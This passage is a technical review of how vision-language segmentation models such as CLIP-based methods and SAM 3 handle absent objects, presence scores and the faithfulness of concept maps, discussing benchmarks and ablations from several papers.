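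### Captions that name absent objects

In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP can tell a correct caption from one that mentions things not in the picture. They took 500 images from each of three caption datasets and gave each image one correct caption and 27 altered ones.

GPT-4 inserted absent objects into 21 of the altered captions. Three were chosen at random, three because they are common in the dataset, and three because they often occur alongside the objects in the picture. Each group of three gives seven captions, one for every combination of one, two or three objects. In the other six captions, GPT-4 removed an object or changed a detail such as a colour.

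CLIP gets an image right if the correct caption has the highest similarity of the 28 captions. Random guessing would succeed 3.6% of the time. Three standard versions of CLIP scored between 14.1% and 19.0%. The best of the other models, BLIP2, scored 48.7%.

These scores sound worse than they are, because one wrong caption out of 27 is enough to fail. If the 27 comparisons were independent, a model that got 93% of them right would pass on only 14% of the images, since 0.93²⁷ is about 0.14. They aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a score of 14% doesn't mean that CLIP prefers the average false caption. Some of the failures may not involve absent objects, because a caption with an object removed can still be true of the picture, only less complete.

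Liu and colleagues blame the training data and the loss. The wrong captions in a batch belong to other images and usually describe something quite different, so CLIP can reject them without noticing details. Their results support this explanation. When they continued CLIP's training with altered captions added to the batch, one version's score rose from 14.3% to 82.5%, while its average accuracy on ordinary image classification barely changed. Training a larger version on only 160 images raised its score from about 20% to 60%.

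The test concerns whole images and always includes a correct caption, so a model could pass every time without being able to detect when all the captions are wrong. For segmentation, the test shows that standard CLIP is weak at detecting that a named object is missing, even when there is a better description to compare against.

### Queries that appear in the mask but not in the picture

Wysoczańska and colleagues describe the patch-level version of the problem in *CLIP-DINOiser*. They define false positive queries as prompts that appear in the final segmentation but are not depicted in the image. In their example pictures, MaskCLIP's masks become noisier when the list contains several such queries, and its false regions grow with the number of words. The paper doesn't count these regions.

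In one of their photos, the model labelled an area of snow "snowboard". The label is wrong whether or not a snowboard is also in view. The two words appear in similar contexts, and presumably in many of the same captions, so "snowboard" may have been the closest available label for the snow.

CLIP-DINOiser removes the label with a background filter. An existing segmenter called FOUND, which was trained without labels, separates the foreground of an image from the rest without knowing any class names. The filter changes a patch's label to "background" if the patch meets both of these conditions:

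- FOUND places it outside the foreground.
- The softmax share of its best class is below 0.99.

With DINO's similarities, the score on VOC was 53.7% without a filter, 60.1% with FOUND alone and 62.1% with both conditions. On COCO Object, the scores were 29.9%, 32.1% and 34.1%. FOUND sometimes discards objects that are partly hidden or in cluttered scenes, and the second condition keeps those with a confident label.

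The filter removes uncertain labels from scenery. It would not correct a cat labelled "dog", because the cat is in the foreground. Whether it helps also depends on what the user counts as background. In another example it clears a label from a cabinet, which improves the score because VOC has no class for cabinets. A user searching for the cabinet, or the snow, could lose it the same way. Wysoczańska and colleagues apply the filter only on VOC and COCO Object, where the classes are objects and everything else counts as background.

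### Removing names from the list

Removing absent classes from the list before segmenting would keep them from winning pixels. In a simple version of this, MaskCLIP by Zhou and colleagues calls the absent classes "distractors" and drops every class whose confidence stays below 0.5 at all positions. If that confidence is a softmax share, the rule fails to remove an absent class that scores high on even one patch, as "dog" did in the earlier example with a share of 0.94 on a patch of cat fur.

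Chen and colleagues measured how much naming absent classes lowers segmentation scores. An average ADE20K test image shows only about ten of the 150 classes. They started from SCLIP, which modifies CLIP's last attention layer, and repaired its maps by multiplying them with CLIP's self-attention. Without the repair, SCLIP scored 15.6% on ADE20K. With the repair, it scored 7.6% when given the full list of names and 37.5% when given only the names of the classes in each image. On VOC, the three scores were 59.4%, 24.0% and 72.0%.

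The last two runs differ only in whether the absent names are on the list, so including those names lowered the score by 30 points on ADE20K and 48 on VOC. This is cleaner evidence than the 14-point loss in FA-Seg, because FA-Seg's predicted list could also omit classes that were present.

The repair helps a lot with a short class list but does harm with a full one. According to Chen and colleagues, it reinforces irrelevant classes along with the right ones. An invented example shows how this can happen. Four patches show a cat, grass, a wall and the sky. On each patch, the correct class has a share of about 0.6 and the absent class "plant" has 0.35, so "plant" wins nowhere. The repair then averages the patches, with a weight of 0.4 for the patch itself and 0.2 for each of the others. Each real class is strong on only one patch, so its share there falls to about 0.3 or less. "Plant" has the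 same share everywhere, so it stays at 0.35 and wins all four patches.

FreeCP, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, removes classes in two steps. It begins with what they call redundant classes, those not present in the image. For each class it compares the map before the repair, X, with the map after it, Y:

consistency = Σ XY / Σ (X + Y − XY)

FreeCP measures a class's consistency with an IoU for maps with soft values and removes the class if its consistency falls below a threshold. A real object's map should keep its shape under the repair, while an absent class's map should change a lot.

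As written, the formula also penalises weak maps. If X and Y both equal x on every patch, the consistency is x / (2 − x). This gives 0.82 when x is 0.9 but only 0.21 when x is 0.35, even though X and Y are identical in both cases. The step therefore removes some classes because their shares are low, which fits the remark by Chen and colleagues that it eliminates many "weakly-responsive incorrect classes".

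FreeCP then looks for ambiguous classes, those whose repaired maps overlap heavily, such as "river" and "water". It cuts the disputed region out of the image, encodes the crop with CLIP and compares it with detailed descriptions of each candidate class, which a language model wrote in advance. The best-matching class keeps the region, and the maps of the other candidates are set to zero there.

The ablation shows the mIoU in percent for each combination of steps. (The unrepaired scores differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate run.)

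| Setting | VOC | COCO Object | Cityscapes | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.8 | 34.5 | 32.0 | 17.2 | 23.2 |
| Repair only | 27.5 | 11.9 | 26.0 | 9.1 | 14.3 |
| Repair, redundant classes removed | 65.8 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 17.8 | 24.1 |
| Repair, ambiguous classes resolved | 37.7 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Repair and both steps | 65.8 | 37.2 | 33.3 | 18.4 | 24.9 |

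Nearly all of the recovery comes from removing the redundant classes. Resolving ambiguous classes adds at most 0.8 points more, and doing so before removing the redundant ones gives a VOC score of 57.3%, lower than with no repair.

On VOC, FreeCP gets within about six points of the run given the true classes. On ADE20K it reaches 18.4%, compared with 37.5% for that run, so most of the loss caused by absent names remains. Chen and colleagues use a low removal threshold on datasets with many classes to avoid losing small objects. This presumably lets many absent classes through. They also set the thresholds for each dataset using what they know about it, which a user with an arbitrary photo and class list couldn't do.

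FreeCP can distinguish between "cat" and "dog" if both are on the class list. If only "dog" is listed, its map on an image of a cat may well be strong and keep its shape under the repair. Forced selection can therefore produce a map that passes the consistency test, because the test measures whether a map is stable.

Long lists of classes cause the same problem in aerial images. *SegEarth-OV3* (2025) gives the example of confusion between "low vegetation" and "sports field". Both *SegEarth-OV3* and *ActiveSAM* (2026) suppress or drop absent classes using SAM 3's presence score, which comes from a trained part of the model.

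### Segmenting from a single word

A user looking for a boat will probably type only "boat". Given only that word, CLIP, like ConceptAttention, assigns the whole picture to "boat". *Test-time Contrastive Concepts for Open-world Semantic Segmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Wysoczańska, Vobecky and colleagues, 2024) studies this case and adds a label for "anything else", so that a correct answer marks the boat and leaves the sea, the sky and the swimmers unlabelled.

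A threshold on the similarity is hard to set, as it is for ConceptAttention's raw scores. The similarities for matching and non-matching patches reportedly aren't easy to separate, so a threshold that works tends to be fitted to one query or dataset. One would expect this from a loss that ignores the absolute level of similarity.

Their alternative is to add contrasting concepts, most commonly "background". This is a wider version of the background concepts used with ConceptAttention. In LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images from the same source as CLIP's training data, they found that "background" occurs in captions more often than any VOC class name. The images with such captions vary widely, which may be why the word works as a general contrast.

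But "background" has no fixed meaning. Many images captioned with "background" contain trees, so a query for "tree" competes with a prompt that partly means the same thing. Some methods instead use a fixed list of background words, such as "sky", "forest" and "building". Users then can't search for any of those, and the list suits only the kind of image it was written for.

Wysoczańska and colleagues therefore generate contrasts for each query, such as "water" for "boat". They use either the text of the model's training data or a language model to find things likely to appear in the same picture as the queried object. If boats and water nearly always share a caption, training pulls both towards the same text vector, and a patch of water ends up similar to "boat". Adding "water" to the list gives that patch a better match. When there are several queries, the method leaves out any contrast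 too similar to one of them, because it would take pixels that should go to that query.

Ordinary benchmarks can't measure the benefit of generated contrasts because they supply all the class names, which already act as contrasts for each other. The paper proposes a metric called IoU-single, which scores one query at a time without the dataset's other class names. The generated contrasts consistently improved results across the seven segmentation methods or backbones tested.

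This method targets the edges of a present object more than the rejection of an absent one. It looks for contrasts that tend to appear with the queried concept, and these don't always look like it. To reject "dog" on a photo of a cat, the method would need "cat" among its contrasts, which is quite likely because cats and dogs share many captions. For "polar bear" on a photo of a teddy bear in the snow, the likely contrasts are "snow" and "ice", so the teddy bear would still be labeled "polar bear".

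### Present classes that win no pixels

Adding names to the list of classes can take pixels away from true labels as well as false ones. *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (Yan, 2026) studies classes that are in the images and on the list but almost never appear in the output.

Yan added a trained readout to a frozen image encoder. The encoder gives each patch a vector, and the readout learns a correction to that vector. The score for a class is the scaled cosine between the corrected vector and the text vector of the class name. Yan trained the readout on the 171 classes of COCO-Stuff, then tested it with other lists of names. A class counts as collapsed if its IoU is below 1%.

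| Test list | mIoU before training | mIoU after training | Collapsed before | Collapsed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL Context, 59 classes | 36.1 | 54.5 | 0 | 1 |
| ADE20K, 150 classes | 23.7 | 20.5 | 12 | 51 |
| PASCAL Context, 459 classes | 8.6 | 9.1 | 122 | 223 |
| ADE20K, 847 classes | 9.9 | 4.5 | 394 | 679 |

Of the 51 classes that had collapsed on the 150-class list, 28 scored above 10% before training. About half of the 51 won no pixels. Such collapses may not show in the average. On the 459-class list, mIoU rose by half a point while the number of collapsed classes nearly doubled.

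The before-and-after comparison may not isolate the effect of training, because the frozen and trained scores appear to use different sets of the encoder's vectors. But stopping the same training run after one pass through the data gave 28.3% on the 150-class list, higher than either the frozen or the fully trained readout. This suggests that the later training caused much of the decline.

### How a class is outvoted

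Under the usual loss, each training step moves a patch's vector towards the text vector of the correct name and away from those of the other names on the training list. Yan found that over 99.8% of this change lies in the directions these text vectors span. Training therefore improves the readout for an unlisted name only to the extent that the name's own text vector points in those directions.

Suppose text vectors have two entries, with (1, 0) for "tree", which is on the training list, and (0.8, 0.6) for "palm", which isn't. A patch of palm starts with the vector (0.7, 0.7). It resembles the trees in the training images, so training adds a multiple of the "tree" vector to it:

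| Amount of "tree" added | Score for "tree" | Score for "palm" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.98 | "palm" |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.78 | "palm" |
| 2 | 2.70 | 2.58 | "tree" |

The score for "palm" goes up in every row. It loses because "tree" gains 1 point for every 0.8 that "palm" gains. (The table uses plain dot products. Cosines would divide both scores in a row by the same length and leave the label unchanged.)

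Yan's measurements fit this account. When a collapsed class's pixels go to another name, that name is a close neighbour in 93% to 96% of cases. Palms go to "tree", for example, and pool tables to "table". The frozen vectors still contain information about the lost class, as the second entry of the palm's vector does in the example. A linear classifier trained with labels on these vectors scored 28.6% on the collapsed classes, compared with 0.11% for the trained readout. Shrinking the learned correction, which amounts to moving up the table, raised IoU by 15 points for classes whose names are far from the training list.

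Before the model runs on any image, the similarity between a class name and its nearest training name also predicts which classes will collapse. Yan reports an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.96 for this ranking. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen collapsed class ranks below a randomly chosen surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Yan split the training list into two halves and trained one readout on each, using the same images, to test whether the list causes the collapse. A test class's IoU ended 2.6 points above that of the frozen readout when the class had a counterpart in the training half, and 18.2 points below when the counterpart was in the other half. Swapping in unrelated names made no difference.

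Yan reports that removing "sky" from the training list raised mIoU on the 150 classes from 20.5% to 46.9%, and attributes the gain to "sky" having taken pixels from other classes. This figure needs independent confirmation. It is nine points higher than CAT-Seg's, the best of the published methods in Yan's comparison. It also seems hard to reconcile with another of Yan's experiments, in which removing the names that attract the most pixels left the collapse unchanged because other names took over. Either many of the 51 collapsed classes recovered without "sky", which would be surprising given that experiment, or the other 99 improved enormously. If the collapsed classes had stayed near zero, the other 99 would need an average IoU of about 71%, up from 31%.

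The study is a single-author preprint about trained readouts over frozen features. Its main encoder is TIPSv2, an image-text model other than CLIP, but the ranking also held for versions of CLIP. The study doesn't show that raw attention maps or ConceptAttention's maps lose classes in this way, because those maps aren't trained on a list of names.

However, names compete for pixels even without training. Twelve of the 150 classes scored below 1% before any training. Yan also added a decoy, a name close to that of an existing class, to the list at test time, and it took pixels from the existing class in both the frozen and the trained readout. Changing only the wording had large effects on the trained readout. "Flag" scored 0% and "banner" 28.5% for the same objects, while replacing "curtain" with "drape" lowered the score from 54.9% to 21.6%.

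An empty region for "palm" can therefore mean that the photo has no palms, or that "tree" outscored "palm" on all of them. The readout's confidence doesn't distinguish these cases. On the pixels of classes far from the training list, the winning name had an average share of 0.52, while the true class had 0.038. A missing region is evidence of absence only if we know that no rival name won the pixels, and a shaded region is evidence of presence only if a better name was available. Changing the list to fix one of these errors can cause the other. If the user deletes "tree" so that "palm" can win the palms, "palm" may also win the pixels of an oak.

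## SAM 3: deciding presence separately from location

In CLIP segmentation, the result for "palm" depends on whether "tree" is also on the list of candidate names. SAM 3, a segmentation model from Meta, needs no such list. It takes one phrase at a time and can return no mask if nothing matches. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) trained it on images in which people and AI models had either outlined every object that matched a phrase or confirmed that there was none.

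### How the two scores combine

SAM 3 divides a 1008-pixel image into a grid of 72 by 72 patches and combines the patch vectors with the phrase. A decoder then proposes 200 candidate objects, each with a mask and a match score. The match score is the estimated probability that the candidate fits the phrase, assuming the concept is somewhere in the image. A separate vector, the presence token, produces one presence score for the whole image, the estimated probability that the concept is there at all. The final score of a candidate is the product:

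P(candidate matches) = P(candidate matches | concept is present) × P(concept is present)

SAM 3 keeps candidates that score at least 0.5.

Suppose the photo shows a cat and the query is "dog". One candidate mask follows the cat's outline exactly and has a match score of 0.90. If the presence score is 0.05, the final score is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and SAM 3 returns no mask. With a presence score of 0.95, the same candidate would score 0.855 and pass. A candidate cannot score higher than the presence score, so SAM 3 rejects every mask when the presence score is below the 0.5 threshold, even if the outline is accurate.

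Carion and colleagues score presence separately from location because recognising a concept can depend on the whole scene, while locating an object depends on details in one place. They found it counterproductive to use each candidate for both tasks.

SAM 3 also produces a map that scores every pixel for the phrase, and it applies the same presence score to this map. *CoCo-SAM3* (2026) gives the formula for the pixel scores, which uses a sigmoid in place of a softmax:

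P(x) = σ(a(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(x)))

Here a(x) is the raw score at pixel x. Unlike softmax shares, sigmoid outputs depend on the absolute level of the raw scores. A raw score of 2 gives an output of 0.88, and subtracting 10 from that raw score lowers the output to 0.0003. The sigmoid is the same as a softmax between the phrase's score and a fixed score of 0. Training on masks teaches the model which pixels should score above 0.

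The pixel map is finer than the patch grid, with 288 by 288 cells, each 3.5 pixels wide, and the layers that enlarge it were trained on outlined objects. Gah and Owusu (2026), in *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration*, tried to improve SAM 3's outlines by redrawing a narrow band around each one with a second SAM 3 pass. In a small test on PASCAL VOC, this raised their score by only 0.02 points. They take this to mean that the outlines were already tight, but the second pass used the same model and could repeat its errors.

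### Training on absent concepts

Carion and colleagues train the presence score with a loss term that CLIP lacks, which depends on whether the concept is in the image. For a presence score p, the loss is −log p if the concept is present and −log(1 − p) if it is absent. If the query is "dog" and the photo shows only a cat, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30 and a score of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.05.

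About 88% of the image-phrase pairs in SAM 3's main training dataset are negatives, meaning that the phrase matches nothing in the image. Some are hard negatives, for which an earlier version of SAM 3 had wrongly drawn a mask. For example, if that version outlined a cat when given "dog", the pair is useful for training because it corrects an error the model made.

SAM 3 trains its match scores only on examples where the queried concept is present. A wrong object can therefore get a high match score when the concept is absent, and the model has to use the presence score to reject it. When Carion and colleagues also trained the model to lower every candidate's match score for absent concepts, the overall score fell from 54.0 to 52.2.

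*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) tested SAM 3 without that rejection by fixing the presence score at 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model then returned no mask for only 22.4% of absent concepts, down from 99.6%, so forced selection reappeared in a model trained on masks.

The 99.6% is an average over three sets of queries. Two of them use "camouflaged object" or "salient object", phrases that SAM 3 rejects on almost every image, even where they apply. The third uses ordinary category names on images known to lack them. Since no set can exceed 100%, SAM 3 must have rejected more than 98% of these queries. But the paper doesn't report how many of the absent categories resembled something in the picture, as a dog resembles a cat.

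### Scoring presence apart from masks

The SAM 3 paper measures masks and presence separately. On images that contain the concept, it computes pmF₁, which combines the share of returned masks that are correct with the share of true objects found. It measures presence with a Matthews correlation coefficient, IL_MCC, which depends only on whether the model returned any mask for an image:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

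TP is the number of images with the concept for which the model returned a mask, and FN is the number for which it returned none. FP and TN are the same counts for images without the concept. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose 20 images contain a dog and 80 don't. If the model returns a mask for 18 of the 20 and for 8 of the 80, the coefficient is 0.73. The main metric, cgF₁, multiplies this by pmF₁, so a pmF₁ of 65 would give a cgF₁ of about 47. A method that returned a mask for every image, as any method using ConceptAttention's mean cut-off does, would have TN and FN both at zero. The coefficient would then be 0 divided by 0, which by convention counts as 0, so cgF₁ would also be 0 even if every mask on a dog were perfect.

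The two parts of the metric aren't fully independent. If SAM 3 wrongly rejects a dog that is present, IL_MCC falls, and pmF₁ falls too because the dog's mask is missing.

The table shows the presence and hard-negative ablations on SA-Co/Gold, the part of the paper's benchmark with three annotators per image-phrase pair. The two ablations used different training runs, so only rows from the same ablation are comparable.

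| Test | Setting | pmF₁ | IL_MCC | cgF₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence output | Without | 65.4 | 0.77 | 50.7 |
| Presence output | With | 63.4 | 0.82 | 52.2 |
| Hard negatives per image | 0 | 62.4 | 0.44 | 28.3 |
| Hard negatives per image | 5 | 62.9 | 0.62 | 39.4 |
| Hard negatives per image | 30 | 62.8 | 0.68 | 43.0 |

Training on hard negatives raises IL_MCC by 0.24 and barely affects the masks. The separate presence output raises IL_MCC by 0.05 but lowers pmF₁ by two points, possibly because it also rejects some objects that are present. The hard-negative runs skipped the training stage for the presence output, so the model must have learned to reject absent concepts through its other scores. Hard negatives therefore seem to matter more than the separate output.

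The full SAM 3 model also judges presence less accurately than human annotators, with an IL_MCC of 0.82 compared with their 0.94. When Carion and colleagues replaced the presence score with the judgement of a language model fine-tuned to check annotations, IL_MCC rose to 0.86 and cgF₁ rose from 54.0 to 61.2.

### Sports courts seen from above

In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3 on aerial and satellite images, which look quite different from ordinary photos. They queried every class name on every image, including classes that were absent from the image. In one image, SAM 3 segmented tennis courts as basketball courts. In others, it labelled the grass of a baseball outfield a "ground track field" and drew "airplane" boxes around windmills.

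To measure how much such errors lower the score, they used the true labels to delete every detection of a class that wasn't in the image. The table gives the mAP for whole objects, which ranks the detections of each class and counts one as correct if it overlaps a true object enough. This mAP is averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 IoU, so it isn't comparable with the pixel-based mAP used for concept maps. DIOR has 20 classes and is scored on boxes, while iSAID has 15 classes and is scored on masks.

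| Input to SAM 3 | DIOR | iSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 11.67 | 11.85 |
| Class names, with true class presence supplied | 13.11 | 12.70 |
| A box around one true object, present classes only | 67.35 | 32.81 |

Supplying the true presence of each class raised SAM 3's score by only 1.44 points on DIOR and 0.85 on iSAID. Dabaja and Celik conclude that missed objects are a bigger problem than false detections. The results with boxes support this, although each box reveals one of the objects being scored. For baseball diamonds on iSAID, SAM 3 scored 0 with text alone, even when true presence was supplied, and 42 with a box around one diamond.

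The average gain is small, but some classes improved more. On DIOR, expressway toll stations went from 2.9 to 8.4 and basketball courts from 3.1 to 4.8. The filter can't correct mix-ups between classes that are both present. If an image contains a tennis court and a basketball court, a tennis court labelled "basketball court" stays in the results. mAP also doesn't measure how often SAM 3 wrongly accepts an absent class, because mAP depends on the ranking of detections and not on the 0.5 cut-off. Dabaja and Celik chose their example images by hand and didn't count how often each kind of error occurred.

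They also used the presence score alone to classify 10,000 aerial images into 30 scene types, choosing the highest-scoring name for each image. The chosen name was correct for 37% of the images, compared with 69% for a large version of CLIP. Some of the errors may be correct presence judgements, because each image has a single label and a picture of a school can also contain a parking lot. But "school" wasn't among the five highest-scoring names for any of the 300 school images.

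Even on ordinary photos, presence scores don't decide which label a pixel should get. *ActiveSAM* points out that SAM 3 scores each phrase separately, so "rider" and "person" can both correctly score high on the same pixels. A pipeline that needs one label per pixel has to add its own rule. *ActiveSAM* compares the scores for all the phrases with typical patterns for each class. When no class reaches its threshold, it keeps the class with the highest presence score, so one candidate reaches the next stage even if the image contains none of the listed classes.

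### Rejections that depend on wording

The wording of a query can also cause SAM 3 to reject a concept that is plainly visible. Gah and Owusu found that "a photo of a {class}", a standard CLIP template, returned no masks on any of the images they tested, so they used the class name alone. They attribute the failure to SAM 3's training on short phrases, which makes the template unfamiliar. Another possibility is that the phrase literally describes a photograph, and most images of a dog don't have a photograph in them. Gah and Owusu mention the result in passing and don't report the number of images or the presence scores, so it isn't certain that the presence score caused the rejections.

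Wu and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On a test set of photos with transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted "glass" on 93% of the images and "see-through object" on 1%. Before SAM 3 applied the presence score, its pixel map had an IoU of 0.88 for "glass" and 0.84 for "see-through object", so the model had located the glass almost equally well for both phrases.

On a set of photos with camouflaged animals, SAM 3 accepted "camouflaged object" as present in only 2% of the images. The IoU was 0.01 with rejected images counted as empty masks, and it rose to 0.47 when the researchers fixed the presence score at 1. They changed nothing else, so the presence score caused the difference. "Camouflaged object" is arguably a vague request for a model built to find named things, but vagueness is a weaker explanation for the result on "see-through object".

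Fixing the presence score at 1 makes the model return masks for most absent concepts. Wu and colleagues instead trained a new presence output, using images known to lack the concept as negatives, and kept this training from altering the maps. Their model, UNVEIL, returned a map for 98.8% of present concepts and none for 84.7% of absent ones, compared with 35.9% and 99.6% for SAM 3 on the same queries. UNVEIL's training data came from the same seven tasks as the test, so these figures don't show how it would handle other unusual phrases.

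### Using SAM 3 to check another model's map

A user could run SAM 3 alongside ConceptAttention and discard the "dog" map whenever SAM 3 finds no dog. On a cat photo, this would often remove a false region. But if the query were "see-through object" and the photo showed a drinking glass, SAM 3 would probably reject the phrase because of its wording, and the user would discard the map even if FLUX's vectors matched the glass perfectly.

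Agreement between the models isn't evidence about FLUX's features either. SAM 3's main training set has 52 million masks and 4 million different phrases, and both its masks and its rejections depend on these labels. Its encoder was first trained much like CLIP, on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, and only later learned from masks and absent phrases. An accurate presence score from SAM 3 therefore suggests that training on labelled data can produce such a score, but not that CLIP or a diffusion model already contains an equivalent signal.

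## What a concept map shows about what a model sees

People use a bright "cat" region in a concept map to support three different claims: that the image contains a cat (presence), that the model's features at that spot carry information about a cat (encoding), and that the model relied on this information to produce its output, such as a picture, a label or an answer (use).

When a method must assign every patch to one of the queries, its map can't establish that a concept is present in the image. If a cat's patches are assigned to "dog" only because "grass" and "sky" match them even worse, the map is not evidence of a dog. It still supports a weaker claim about what the model encodes, which is that the cat's patches match "dog" better than they match the other queries.

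Halos matter less for judging whether a concept is present than for finding where the model encodes it, because they blur the location. But some halos can reflect where the information is in the model. Attention mixes some of the cat's content into the vectors of nearby grass patches, so a map that shades the grass can accurately locate the model's information about the cat even though it extends past the cat itself. Comparing the map with a human-drawn outline can't distinguish this kind of halo from an error in the map.

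Even a concept map with perfect edges and no response to absent concepts would show only what an observer can read from the model's features, not whether the model uses the concept. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, therefore draws two maps for each concept. The presence map marks where a detector finds the concept, and the contribution map estimates how much the concept at each spot changes the detector's output compared with a baseline.

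### ConceptAttention is a read-out

Helbling and colleagues write that their maps shed light on how a diffusion model "sees" an image. The maps can't show that the added word "cat" influenced the image, because image patches never attend to the concept tokens and FLUX would draw exactly the same picture without them.

The patches' own output vectors influence the picture because later layers build on them. However, a concept map measures these vectors in only one direction, and the later layers may depend on others. Suppose a patch has the output vector (3, 1) and "cat" has the vector (1, 0), which gives a score of 3. If the later layers used only the second entry, changing the first entry to 0 would darken that patch on the map but leave the picture unchanged. Real layers don't separate directions this cleanly, but the map alone doesn't show how much they rely on the "cat" direction.

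For a real photograph, the claim that the model uses what the map shows barely applies. FLUX receives a copy of the photo that is about half noise and estimates how to remove the noise. ConceptAttention discards that estimate, so FLUX never produces a finished picture or an answer that could depend on the cat. The map describes how an image generator encodes a noised copy of the photo, and different random noise would give somewhat different scores. It is not evidence about how another model, such as one that answers questions about photos, encodes the same picture.

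### What agreement with human outlines supports

The case for encoding is much stronger. ConceptAttention's masks overlap well with human outlines without any training on those outlines, so the information about location must come from FLUX's features. The same steps applied to value vectors gave poor masks, which shows that the procedure doesn't automatically produce high overlap. The scores on photos with several classes are better evidence that the features connect locations with particular words, because DINO's map used no words and nearly matched ConceptAttention's on single objects.

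*Diffusion Probe* (2026) partly supports the presence claim for generated images. It examines cross-attention maps for prompt words in the early steps of generation, including maps from FLUX. The map for an object's word quickly became compact and stable when the model went on to draw the object properly, but spread over irrelevant regions or shifted from step to step when it did not. A map's shape and stability may therefore help indicate whether a concept is present, even though some patch is always the brightest. This result concerns words that can influence the picture, so it may not hold for ConceptAttention's added concepts or for photos.

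*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) calls a map accurate if it matches human annotations and faithful if it identifies the features that drive the model's response. A map can be one without the other. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows a map for "building" that strongly highlights the upper-left corner of the image, possibly because the classifier behind it responds to sky. This map would score badly against an outline of the building, but it might correctly show what the classifier relied on. Adjusting the map to fit the building would hide that reliance.

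### When the top concept isn't in the picture

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) tests presence and location together in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which explain an existing classifier in terms of named concepts. For each concept, such as "white throat", the method finds a direction in the classifier's features that separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's value for the concept is its position along that direction. A final layer multiplies the values by learned weights and adds them up to choose a class. A concept's importance for an image is its value times its weight.

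The dataset contained about 11,800 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled concepts. The concept ranked most important for an image was present in only 49.3% of the test images and 55.4% of the correctly classified ones. For an American redstart with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

Part of this may come from how the ranking works. When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top one was present in 84.3% of the test images, so multiplying by the weights caused most of the errors. Multiplying a negative value by a negative weight also gives a positive product. If a model correctly scores "white throat" low, and the low score counts towards "American redstart", the concept could rank near the top because it is absent, and the test would count that as a mistake.

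The location results are harder to explain away. The dataset has no outlines for the concepts, so the researchers used the marked centres of 12 body parts, which they could match to 89 concepts. They then checked whether the centre fell in the hottest part of the map for the most important concept:

| Part of the image counted as hot | Centre inside it | Expected if placed at random |
|---|---|---|
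| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The maps beat random placement by only 5 to 9 points. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the image, so a map that always marked the middle might also beat random placement. In one example, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's whole body.

Aysel and colleagues partly blame correlations between concepts. If grey legs usually occur on birds with a certain plumage, a model can predict grey legs from the plumage instead of the legs themselves. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Heo (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested a related problem by changing parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept. This changed the concept predictions in many of the models they studied.

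These results don't transfer directly to ConceptAttention. The bird study used trained directions in a small classifier and tested them on fine details, whereas ConceptAttention was tested mostly on whole objects, which it located far better. Unlike the published tests of ConceptAttention, the bird study checked whether the highest-ranked concept was in the picture.

### Explanations that don't reproduce the output

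A test of use needs a link from the explanation to what the model does. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), call an explanation faithful if a simple rule can calculate the model's output from it. Their rule for the score of class i is

ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the image's score for concept k, and αᵢₖ is that concept's importance for class i in the explanation. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the resulting probabilities and the model's gives the share of probability, from 0 to 1, that the explanation puts on the wrong classes.

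They first checked the measure with explanations of known quality. The model's own final-layer weights, which form a perfect explanation, had an error of 0. The error was 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure failed this check. It used a small neural network trained to map the concepts back to the model's features, and in one version the result matched the model's top class 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 98% for the random one.

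Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically on an image classifier, using five concepts per class. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195. Three others scored between 0.878 and 0.932, about as badly as the random explanation. A method can have a large error even if it usually picks the same top class as the model. One called ICE did so for 98.9% of the images but had an error of 0.628.

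The test is demanding because some of these methods were designed for more complex rules than a weighted sum. It also covers only a model's final layer. ConceptAttention reads from layers well before the output and assigns no importance to its concepts, so Kumar and Ahuja's test can't score it, and its faithfulness hasn't been measured.

### Locating the evidence and still answering wrongly

Models that answer questions about images can apparently locate the evidence they need without making full use of it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image needed to answer a question. In several families of model, the deeper layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting the regions that these layers attended to improved the answers without further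 training.

Attention to the right region doesn't prove that the model extracted the right content from it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that one model often gave wrong answers while attending to the right place. The test images included altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals. The paper also reports that image encoders represent the relevant details, and it attributes the errors to memorised knowledge, such as the usual number of legs. A heat map highlighting the altered part would therefore be a poor guide to the model's answer.

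Whether a map shows what the model uses can also depend on timing. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, points out that a map may keep highlighting a cue after changing that location is no longer enough to control the prediction. By then, the information has entered later stages of the computation.

### The word "glasses" in a negative prompt

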